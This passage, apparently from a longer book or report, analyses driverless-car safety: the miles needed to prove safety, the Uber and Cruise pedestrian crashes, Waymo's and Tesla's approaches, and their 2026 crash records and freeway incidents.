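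Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the cars would have to drive for testers to estimate their death rate, rather than just set an upper limit on it. An estimate to within 20 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, requires about 96 deaths. If the cars are about as deadly as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles. Safer cars would have to drive farther, and cars twice as safe would need twice the distance.

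The larger the cars' safety advantage over human drivers, the fewer miles it takes to show that it exists. If their death rate is 20 per cent below the human one, they must drive about 11 billion miles for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If it is 50 per cent below, the same formula gives roughly 1.1 billion miles.

### Why the long tail slows progress

Rare situations make it slow to improve a driverless car, as well as slow to prove it safe, which is the problem the RAND calculation addresses. Suppose a new system mishandles 1,000 kinds of situation, which together cause one crash every 1,000 miles. The second most common kind occurs half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on down to the thousandth. Assume also that engineers fix the most common kinds first and that every fix works perfectly.

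The fractions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/1,000 add up to about 7.49. The most common situation therefore accounts for 1/7.49 of the risk, or 13.4 per cent, and the hundredth most common accounts for about 0.13 per cent.

| Fixes made | Total risk removed | Share due to the latest fix | Miles between crashes | How often the situation just fixed occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.4% | 13.4% | 1,150 | Every 7,500 miles |
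| 10 | 39.1% | 1.3% | 1,640 | Every 75,000 miles |
| 100 | 69.3% | 0.13% | 3,260 | Every 750,000 miles |
| 500 | 90.7% | 0.027% | 10,800 | Every 3.7 million miles |
| 900 | 98.6% | 0.015% | 71,000 | Every 6.7 million miles |
| 986 | 99.8% | 0.014% | 531,000 | Every 7.4 million miles |

The first 24 fixes remove half the risk and the first 224 remove 80 per cent, much as Nick Rogers of Jaguar Land Rover described the industry's experience. But the car matches the human rate of reported crashes only with the 986th fix. The later fixes also take longer to find, because a test car drives millions of miles, on average, before it meets one of the rarest situations.

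The result depends on how slowly the frequencies fall. If they fell with the square of the rank, the tenth situation would be a hundred times rarer than the first, and fixing the ten most common situations would remove 94 per cent of the risk. An observer who sees only the first few fixes could easily mistake one pattern for the other.

Real engineers have a harder job than those in the example, because fixes can create new faults, as MIT's did, and nobody has a complete list of situations. Even on DARPA's closed course, Boss lost its GPS signal just before the start, apparently because of interference from a giant television screen near the starting area. In the qualifying trials, it had stopped for about a minute because its sensors registered dust from its own wheels as an obstacle.

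Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that if there were enough rare surprises, a company might never reach acceptable safety by driving, waiting for failures and fixing them. The car would also have to detect unfamiliar situations and remain safe in them.

The rarity of dangerous events also hampers machine learning, because ordinary driving provides very few examples of the moments that matter most. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022; published in Nature Communications in 2024) traces problems in perception, prediction, decision-making and validation to this scarcity. Its proposed remedies include learning mainly from the informative events. Liu and Feng prove that discarding the rest leaves the average result unchanged and makes it less noisy, provided that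 the discarded events contribute nothing to that average.

### What can replace the miles

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before release, and called for other methods alongside it. One is to count events more common than deaths.

| What the test must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
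| The rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 per cent below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Counting injuries instead of deaths cuts the required distance by a factor of about 70, and counting crashes cuts it by about 170. But a car that rarely has minor crashes might still fail in some unusual way that kills people. The human benchmark is also less certain for minor crashes, because drivers do not report many of them. By one estimate, the true number is twice the reported number.

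Waymo's researchers took this approach in *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (2023). Human drivers would average less than a tenth of a death over 7.1 million miles, so an absence of deaths would have been almost no evidence of safety, but that distance could reveal a large difference in crash rates. Outsiders have trouble checking such comparisons. Calculating a crash rate requires the number of miles driven, and Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who also work for Waymo, point out that the crash reports companies file with the US road-safety regulator do not include it.

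Another objection is that the RAND calculation ignores everything engineers know about a car before it drives on public roads. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a researcher whose group had reworked the problem argued that nobody would develop a vehicle without "abundant precautions", and that road miles should add to the confidence those precautions provide. The researcher also complained that people still claim great safety on far too little evidence.

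Testers can most reduce the miles they need to drive by creating dangerous situations deliberately. On a test track, they can stage in an afternoon an event that occurs once in seven million miles. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Liu and colleagues trained simulated traffic to behave dangerously at critical moments, then corrected the results for how rarely such behaviour occurs. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. At those rates, a test that required 8.8 billion miles would need only 88,000 to 8.8 million. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) called for crash prediction to "learn from what did not happen".

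If the simulated drivers behave unrealistically, or the testers misjudge how often a situation arises, the estimated crash rate will be wrong no matter how many miles are simulated. A simulator also omits whatever its builders did not think of. MIT could have tested Talos in simulation against thousands of well-behaved cars without encountering one that stopped for nonexistent obstacles and then crept forward.

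Larger fleets have made the original mileages easier to reach. Google had 55 test cars when Kalra and Paddock wrote. A fleet of 3,600, about the size of Waymo's in 2026, could drive 275 million miles in about four months at the pace they assumed, though 8.8 billion would still take eleven years. But a company that gathers evidence this way exposes the public to any remaining faults while it does so. Kalra and Paddock therefore recommended pilot schemes in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share liability, and regulations that change as evidence comes in.

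## Two crashes with pedestrians: Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

Uber was gathering evidence this way on public roads when one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Five and a half years later, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco dragged an injured woman about 20 feet. Both cars recorded what their sensors and software were doing, so investigators could separate software faults from the decisions of the people who ran the cars.

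### Tempe, 18 March 2018

Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at about ten in the evening, away from any crossing. A Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system was approaching at 44 miles an hour, with an employee in the driver's seat to supervise. The timeline below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

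| Seconds before impact | How the software labelled Herzberg | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along that lane and nowhere by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
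| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected her early, when the car was about 350 feet away, but the software failed to predict her movement. To predict a path, it combined an object's previous positions with a goal typical of that type of object. For vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along that lane. The software assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it treated them as stationary.

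Whenever the label changed, the software treated the object as new and discarded its earlier positions. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road from left to right, but the software never kept her positions long enough to detect this. MIT's robot had made a similar mistake in a test before the 2007 race.

Even the correct label might not have been enough. Away from a crossing, the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road. It had to predict whether they would cross from their measured movement alone, and it could do so only if it kept labelling them as pedestrians. The NTSB wrote that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Yet Uber used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its safety drivers to expect jaywalkers, and the drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

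### The backups that failed

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake, because Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70 per cent of the acceleration due to gravity. The company was worried about false alarms, and the delay gave the software time to check the hazard or the driver time to take over. But the car did not alert the driver when the delay began.

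After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer do so, so with 0.2 seconds left the car sounded an alert and began planning a gentle slowdown. It hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. If the car had braked at its limit of 7 metres per second squared as soon as it detected the emergency, it would have hit her at roughly 17 miles an hour, ignoring the time brakes take to reach full force.

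The Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg crossing the road. The Volvo system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but a British test centre, Thatcham Research, got broadly similar results on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

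That left the safety driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down six seconds before impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and named her distraction as the probable cause. It found that Uber's poor safety management, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs also contributed.

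Uber had good reason to expect its drivers to stop paying attention. People are bad at watching for rare failures in a machine that usually works, and this driver had supervised the route 73 times. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, while companies such as Cruise still used two (Fortune, 2019). Supervisors rarely checked the cabin videos, but between April 2017 and February 2018 they still caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones.

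### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

Cruise's car had nobody inside to supervise it. Shortly before 9:30 p.m., it was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. Both cars set off when the light turned green. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking, which threw her into the Cruise car's path, and then fled.

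Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out, with the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the two state agencies that regulate driverless taxis. Exponent reconstructed these events:

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
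|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph |
| −0.8 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to steer and brake |
| 0 | It hits her at about 19 mph |
| +1.8 | It stops for less than a tenth of a second, then moves off again |
| +5.8 | Its software registers that one wheel is turning out of step and orders an immediate stop |
| +8.8 | It comes to rest with the woman underneath |

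Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too, since people take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. A computer could react faster, and by Exponent's figures the car could have stopped in time if it had begun braking 0.78 seconds before impact, about two seconds after the Nissan struck her. The software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that might cross, but it did not account for how a collision between them could affect the lane ahead. Exponent counted this as a contributing factor, though it also said that the second collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the first. That seems less likely given its own figures, which left the software about two seconds after the first collision to start braking.

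The dragging had a different cause. After a collision, the software chose between stopping on the spot and pulling over into the outermost lane, based partly on which side of the car was hit. It determined the side from the last tracked positions of nearby objects. By then the lidar sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side collision and chose the milder response, pulling over.

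The car was already in the outermost lane, so it could have satisfied the pull-over rule by staying still. But Cruise's map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, and the car set off to find a better place, reaching almost 8 miles an hour. One of its cameras had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the software did not keep track of them. Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

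Remote assistance did not work as a safeguard at this speed. Cruise told regulators that its remote staff were connected to the car but gave no input until it had stopped for good. Fortune (2024) reported that it was still unclear what they saw, even after the internal investigation. The car could have dragged the pedestrian much farther, because Cruise's cars would normally travel up to 100 feet or a full block while looking for a place to pull over.

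### What Cruise told its regulators

At 3.45 the next morning, a Cruise director posted on an internal channel that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew this before the company briefed officials that day. But its leaders were preoccupied with press reports that blamed Cruise for the initial collision and did not mention the Nissan. They decided not to correct their own public account, and staff kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately after hitting her.

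Cruise briefed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, and then California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued Cruise's driverless permits. At both meetings, staff planned to play a 45-second video without explaining it and wait for questions. A poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody mentioned the dragging, although notes from the preparation for the NHTSA meeting call it the "biggest issue candidly". NHTSA received the full video that afternoon, but Cruise omitted the dragging from its first two written reports to the agency. It added the dragging only in the third report, a month after the crash, when its owner, General Motors (GM), pressed for a fuller account.

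California DMV officials said that the video they saw ended when the car first stopped. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits indefinitely, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). It gave two grounds in its order: that the car's behaviour cast doubt on whether Cruise's vehicles could respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians, and that Cruise had failed to disclose the pull-over manoeuvre, which made it harder for the department to judge whether the cars were safe.

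Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead them. It thought staff had probably played the full video to the DMV, or tried to. Employees said they had shown the whole video to the city's police, fire and transport officials that day and discussed the dragging with them. But Quinn Emanuel interviewed only Cruise employees and contractors, 88 in all, and no regulators. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024), the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that GM was also the law firm's client, and that the findings did not cover GM's internal discussions. Cruise later had to pay a $500,000 fine for lying about the crash, according to a headline in 6abc's *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024).

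### An omitted behaviour and a misapplied rule

Uber's designers had left people crossing a road away from a crossing out of the program's model, though this is ordinary behavior and not a rare event from the long tail. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the company's own drivers could have told the programmers about this omission.

Cruise's pull-over rule was sensible in most circumstances. A car that stops in a traffic lane endangers other people, and California requires a driverless car to reach a low-risk state if it cannot continue driving. The rule did harm because of an unusual chain of events: another driver's car threw a pedestrian in front of the Cruise car, the lidar could detect only her leg, and the map was wrong. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, reportedly called the crash an "edge case", and it was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million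 miles driven by Cruise's cars.

Engineers could still have prevented the dragging without foreseeing the whole chain of events. They could have programmed the car to stay still after any collision that might involve a person until someone had checked around and beneath it. The car would sometimes block a lane after a trivial bump, but the rule would protect people in accidents nobody had imagined. Koopman had argued for this kind of caution in 2018.

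Both companies had made a rare danger worse while trying to avoid a common nuisance. Cruise wanted its cars out of the way of traffic. Uber wanted to avoid braking for hazards that did not exist. That concern was reasonable, because in 25 of its test cars' 37 earlier crashes and incidents, another driver had run into the back of the Uber car. But after Herzberg's death, Uber removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms, at least at the lower speeds it then used.

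### How much of the delay was technical

Uber stopped all road testing the day after the crash and did not resume for nine months. By September 2018 its engineers had new software. In the company's simulation of the crash, this software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian and braked more than four seconds before the original impact. This suggests that the faults behind the crash took about six months to fix. During the pause Uber also created a safety department, retrained its drivers and put a second person back in each car.

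A simulation of one known crash is an easy test, however. When Uber returned to the road in December, its cars drove a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles an hour. A system that needed such limits would have been far from ready to replace Uber's drivers even if the crash had never happened.

Poor disclosure seems to be only part of why the DMV suspended Cruise's permits. Quinn Emanuel blamed it for the suspension, which the firm called a "self-inflicted wound", but the DMV's order also cited the car's behaviour. Cruise's chief legal officer told a colleague that the department's main concern was the car's failure to tell a person from another object underneath it. Full disclosure might not have saved the permits, but it would probably have made them easier to recover. The day after the crash, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they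 could fix the fault. Vogt and another executive decided that the cars' overall record did not justify grounding them.

Cruise also had little public goodwill. In August 2023 the state had authorised Cruise and Waymo to operate driverless cars in San Francisco, although the city had asked the state to set safety requirements first. KQED, a local broadcaster, described growing public opposition and several other recent crashes involving Cruise's cars. After the suspension, San Francisco's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) repeated a call to reverse the unlimited expansion of driverless cars in general.

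Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Vogt resigned and that Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff. According to Mathews (2024), GM's executives insisted for more than a year that the taxis would soon return. But in December 2024 GM stopped funding them and decided to concentrate on driver assistance. It had spent nearly 10 billion dollars on Cruise since 2016, according to IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis*.

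Fortune (2024) reported that GM gave the cost and time of expansion, and growing competition, as its reasons. GM did not mention the crash. But Cruise had lost its California service and much of its staff while Waymo kept operating, so the crash and its handling probably made both problems worse. We cannot know how GM would have judged the same costs if the crash had not happened.

Mismanagement and lost trust explain what happened to Uber and Cruise better than they explain why the whole industry was late. Cruise's crash cannot have caused the industry's missed deadlines, because nearly all the famous ones, including GM's own, had passed by October 2023. Uber's crash came early enough to contribute, but Arizona suspended only Uber's testing, and within two years Waymo said it was running driverless taxis in the suburbs of Phoenix, the same metropolitan area where the crash happened.

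### What two crashes can show

Two crashes are almost worthless as evidence of how often driverless cars hurt people. Suppose Cruise's cars injured one pedestrian in five million miles. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the expected number of injuries over that distance would run from about 0.025 to 5.6, so the true rate could be as high as one injury every 900,000 miles or as low as one every 200 million. That range is too wide to show whether Cruise drove better or worse than people. Estimating the rate requires data from whole fleets over long distances, as in Waymo's comparisons with human drivers.

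A single well-recorded crash is much better evidence of how a system fails than of how often it fails. Uber's software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, so the fault could affect any object that was hard to classify, on any road. One crash was enough to prove that the fault existed and to show engineers what to change. It could not show how many other companies had made the same mistake, or how often Uber's software had mispredicted someone's path without the car hitting them.

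## Waymo and Tesla: two routes to a driverless service

By late 2026 Waymo and Tesla were both carrying passengers in cars with nobody aboard to supervise. Waymo had first removed the human driver in one small area and then enlarged the area, whereas Tesla had sold driver assistance for use almost everywhere and tried to remove the human later. Waymo's fleet has now driven far enough for meaningful crash statistics, while Tesla's driverless cars have driven much less.

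### Waymo: a small area first

Waymo begins in a new city by choosing an operating domain small enough to study closely. Its staff drive the streets in cars that record them with lidar and cameras, and use the recordings to make a detailed map of lanes, kerbs, crossings and traffic lights. The software then drives with an employee behind the wheel. When the company is satisfied with the results, it removes the employee, and usually carries its own staff as passengers before admitting the public. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the same progression from closed courses to phased testing on public roads.

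Like Boss and Junior in 2007, the car uses the map to find its position, which lets it concentrate on whatever is moving or has changed. But roadworks make the map wrong, so the car has to detect from its sensors alone that a lane it planned to use is closed.

Waymo uses three kinds of sensor because each has different weaknesses. Cameras capture signs and the colour of traffic lights but work poorly in glare and darkness. Lidar measures distance precisely, day or night, though heavy rain and fog degrade it. Radar measures speed directly and works in bad weather, but gives a coarse picture. If the software still cannot resolve a situation, it can request advice from remote staff.

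This approach limits what Waymo has to prove, since a taxi that never leaves a sunny suburb does not have to be safe in snow. It is also expensive, because the company pays for sensors, mapping, depots and testing before it earns anything in a new city.

### Tesla: almost everywhere, with a supervisor

Tesla's customers buy the cars and supervise the software that drives them. The cars have cameras around the body and no lidar, and Tesla stopped fitting radar to its mass-market models in 2021. The software steers and brakes on most roads while the owner watches. Tesla collects recordings from these cars, including moments when a driver took over. It trains new software on the recordings and sends the update to the whole fleet. Tesla planned to repeat this until the owner no longer had to watch.

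Tesla's approach is attractive because of its scale, as its customers have driven billions of miles with the system on. A test fleet of a few dozen cars would rarely encounter an event that happens once in seven million miles. Cameras are also cheap enough to put in every car. Musk has long argued that they should be sufficient, because people drive using their eyes.

Supervised miles are poor evidence about unsupervised driving because the crash rate reflects the software and the human together. Suppose the human has to intervene once every 10,000 miles, and each intervention prevents a crash. A typical American owner would intervene about once a year and might think the car could almost drive itself. Without the owner, its crash rate would be about 50 times the reported rate for human drivers. Someone judging from experience in the car could easily forecast driverless cars too early, as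 Musk repeatedly did.

### What changed after 2024

Both companies now rely much more on large learned models. Early in 2024 Tesla released version 12 of its software, in which a neural network trained on recordings of human driving took over most of the decisions previously made by hand-written code. Musk said it replaced more than 300,000 lines of code. An end-to-end system like this turns camera images into driving commands. Programmers don't have to write a rule for passing a parked delivery van, but they also have no rule to check when the car passes one badly.

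Waymo's researchers tried a similar design in October 2024 with EMMA, an experimental model built on Google's Gemini that planned a path directly from camera images. They reported that it could handle only a few images at a time, could not use lidar or radar, and needed a lot of computing power. In December 2025 the company described a compromise it uses on the road. A very large model trains smaller ones that run in the car, and separate software checks the path they propose before the car follows it. Waymo also uses large models to generate simulated traffic, so it can rehearse events its cars have rarely or never encountered.

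Waymo has cut the number of sensors as well. Its Jaguar taxis carry 29 cameras, six radars and five lidars, while the sixth-generation system, announced in 2024, has 13 cameras, six radars and four lidars. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after years of testing on freeways.

Tesla moved towards Waymo's approach. Its Austin taxi service covered only part of the city at first and had remote staff on hand. In January 2026 Tesla began removing the employees who rode in the cars. In September it added the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no pedals or steering wheel. To run without supervision, Tesla had to accept a small operating domain, which its original plan was meant to avoid.

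### Where the services stood in late 2026

Waymo offered driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas in November, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). CNN counted 13, presumably because it drew the boundaries differently, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Fortune reported that month that the company was giving more than half a million rides a week. Waymo's November recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire fleet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Bloomberg had earlier estimated the fleet at about 3,600.

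Tesla's position is harder to establish. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports that in July the company gave its first substantial total for the summer, 380,000 miles with nobody supervising from inside the car. By 3 September the total had passed one million, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). The increase works out at about 14,000 miles a day. If each car drove 150 to 200 miles a day, roughly what Waymo's cars in California seem to manage, Tesla had the equivalent of 70 to 100 unsupervised cars working full time.

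In early December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven ten million "autonomous" miles. Kothari could not tell whether this total included supervised driving (*Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). If all of it was unsupervised, the fleet must have averaged about 100,000 miles a day since September, seven times its summer pace. That would be possible if Tesla had added many cars, but it seems at least as likely that the company also counted supervised miles. The Cybercab was then operating only in Austin and Dallas, and Tesla planned to introduce it in Miami on 10 December.

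| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Initial product | Driverless taxi in a mapped area | Supervised driver assistance for private cars |
| Main sensors | Cameras, lidar, radar | Cameras |
| Unsupervised service | 15 metropolitan areas | Cybercabs in Austin and Dallas, with Miami to follow |
| Unsupervised miles | 271 million by the end of June 2026 | Just over 1 million by early September 2026 |
| Unsupervised fleet | Up to 4,488 cars | Perhaps 70 to 100 in August, judging by mileage |

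The largest Chinese services followed a route closer to Waymo's, with lidar, detailed maps, restricted districts and remote staff. Baidu reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, and a peak of more than 250,000 a week that October. Waymo had reached about the same weekly figure that spring. Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis in large Chinese cities, and WeRide has taken its service to Abu Dhabi. These services show that Waymo's approach works outside the United States, though outsiders have much less crash data to judge their safety than they have for Waymo.

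### Waymo's crash record

In September 2026 Waymo published an analysis of the 271 million driverless miles its service had covered up to the end of June. The company said its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82 per cent (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). It put the reduction in serious crashes at 95 per cent, according to the headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). Loupia (2026) reported in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* that the reduction was larger for pedestrians and cyclists than for injury crashes overall.

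According to the published figures, Waymo had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 per cent. These figures imply totals of about 1,026 crashes for human drivers and 185 for Waymo, or 3.8 and 0.7 per million miles.

Waymo counts every crash its driverless cars are in, whoever caused it. To estimate the crash rate for human drivers, its researchers use police crash records and mileage estimates from the areas where it operates, and adjust them because its taxis spend more time than most cars on busy streets. They also add an estimate of the injury crashes that people never report to the police.

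An error in the human crash rate could matter more than chance. If that rate is exact, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction, based on 185 crashes, runs from about 79 to 84 per cent. Only a very large overestimate of the human rate would erase the difference. If human drivers' injury crash rate were a third lower than Waymo assumes, the rate for its cars would still be 73 per cent lower than theirs.

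The comparison group is a more serious limitation, because it includes drunk, tired and speeding drivers and its cars are on average much older than Waymo's. The analysis therefore supports the claim that replacing average local driving with Waymo's reduces injuries, but it does not show that a Waymo is five times safer than a sober, attentive person in a new car with automatic emergency braking. The findings also apply only to the places and conditions in which Waymo chose to operate, with remote staff available.

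An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, supports the general conclusion. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Waymo's rate implies about 64 crashes, which by the same method gives a reduction of between 60 and 76 per cent. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests that Austin was an exception.

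Hughes (2026) objected in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. This is a good reason to distrust the exact percentages, but Waymo and the insurers' institute both found a large difference, and the data would have to be missing well over half of Waymo's crashes to account for all of it.

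### What 271 million miles say about deaths

The same distance is too short for a reliable comparison of deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used for American drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about three deaths over 271 million miles. If Waymo reduced deaths by the same 82 per cent as injury crashes, the expected number would be about 0.5.

At least two people have died in crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe hit the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then struck him. Neither crash seems to have been Waymo's fault, but the death rate for human drivers includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include these deaths too.

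The RAND formula gives these upper limits, at 95 per cent confidence:

| Deaths counted in 271 million miles | Highest death rate still consistent with the record, per 100 million miles | Miles needed to show a rate no higher than the human one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |

Even with no deaths, Waymo would have fallen just short of the distance it needed. With two deaths, its record is consistent with either a death rate twice that of human drivers or one far below it. Waymo's low rate of serious crashes makes the lower death rate more plausible, because most fatal crashes have the same causes as other severe ones. That argument would fail if the software had a rare fault that killed people without first causing many lesser injuries.

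The human figure may also be a poor benchmark, because it is a national average that includes rural roads, where deaths are more common per mile than in cities. Waymo's 271 million miles come from several versions of its software on two generations of hardware, so they do not measure the safety of any single version of the system.

### Tesla's crash reports

Tesla's claim of "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 miles is weak evidence of safety. Even if "notable" covered every crash that a person would report, the record would show only, with 95% confidence, that the cars crashed less than once every 127,000 miles. Human drivers have a reported crash about every 526,000 miles, so a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have about an even chance of covering 380,000 miles without one.

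The Cybercab then had eight crashes in its first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four happened during driverless taxi work, at no more than about 5 miles an hour. Both crashes with reported injuries happened in faster tests with a test driver aboard. The total therefore combines minor bumps in the taxi service with more serious accidents in testing, and nobody can calculate a crash rate from it without the Cybercab's own mileage.

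Tesla's driver assistance has a longer and more troubling record, though that record covers supervised driving. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more deadly crashes in which Tesla had reported that one of its systems was engaged. Parts of the federal records are blacked out, so readers cannot tell what the system or the driver did.

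*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to Tesla, uses the company's figures to calculate that crashes with airbag deployments away from highways nearly tripled in a year, to 414 between January and September. Use of the system also grew quickly, and a larger share of it took place in cities, where driving is harder. The newsletter argues that crashes grew faster than miles. If so, owners using the system on harder roads may explain some of the deterioration, but that would still be a problem for Tesla, which wants its cars to drive without them.

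### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's worst trouble in 2026 came from events that barely appear in crash statistics. On 18 May its cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. The company paused freeway rides and, in June, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles, as Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026) reported. For driverless cars, a recall usually means a software change or a new restriction rather than a repair at a garage. Waymo's report to the regulator described more than a dozen such incidents, Potter notes, and freeway rides resumed later in the year.

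The problem returned, with eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November, according to the recall documents that Rivers cites. In early November, three Waymos entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. A day later, another came up behind highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. It moved onto the shoulder to pass them, and an officer swerved in front to stop it.

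California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. The earlier fixes had not worked, and a DMV spokesman told KQED that repeated incursions into zones with workers and equipment posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. Its ordinary street service continued. The company must show the DMV that its cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they can return.

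Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents and called them "largely isolated". They were rare relative to total mileage. At their summer pace, Waymo's cars would have driven about 14 million miles in California alone during those 40 days, so there was less than one incident per million miles on all roads. A test fleet of 55 cars, the size of Google's in 2016, would have needed at least five months to encounter one. But only some of those miles were on freeways and very few involved closed lanes, so the failure rate at closures must have been far higher.

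The incidents also show how a fleet differs from a population of human drivers. A person who misreads a line of cones makes an individual mistake, but Waymos run the same software, so three that meet the same cones can all misread them, one after another. For the same reason, a single successful update can correct every car at once, which isn't possible with human drivers.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls. One concerned closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo had no remedy yet except keeping its cars off freeways. The other concerned people directing traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a car obeyed an officer's signal, briefly lost sight of the officer when something blocked its view, and then had a collision. Waymo had finished updating the software for this problem on 6 November.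 The software evidently needed to retain an instruction after the car lost sight of the person giving it, a problem related to the one Uber's software failed to handle in Tempe.

### School buses and floods

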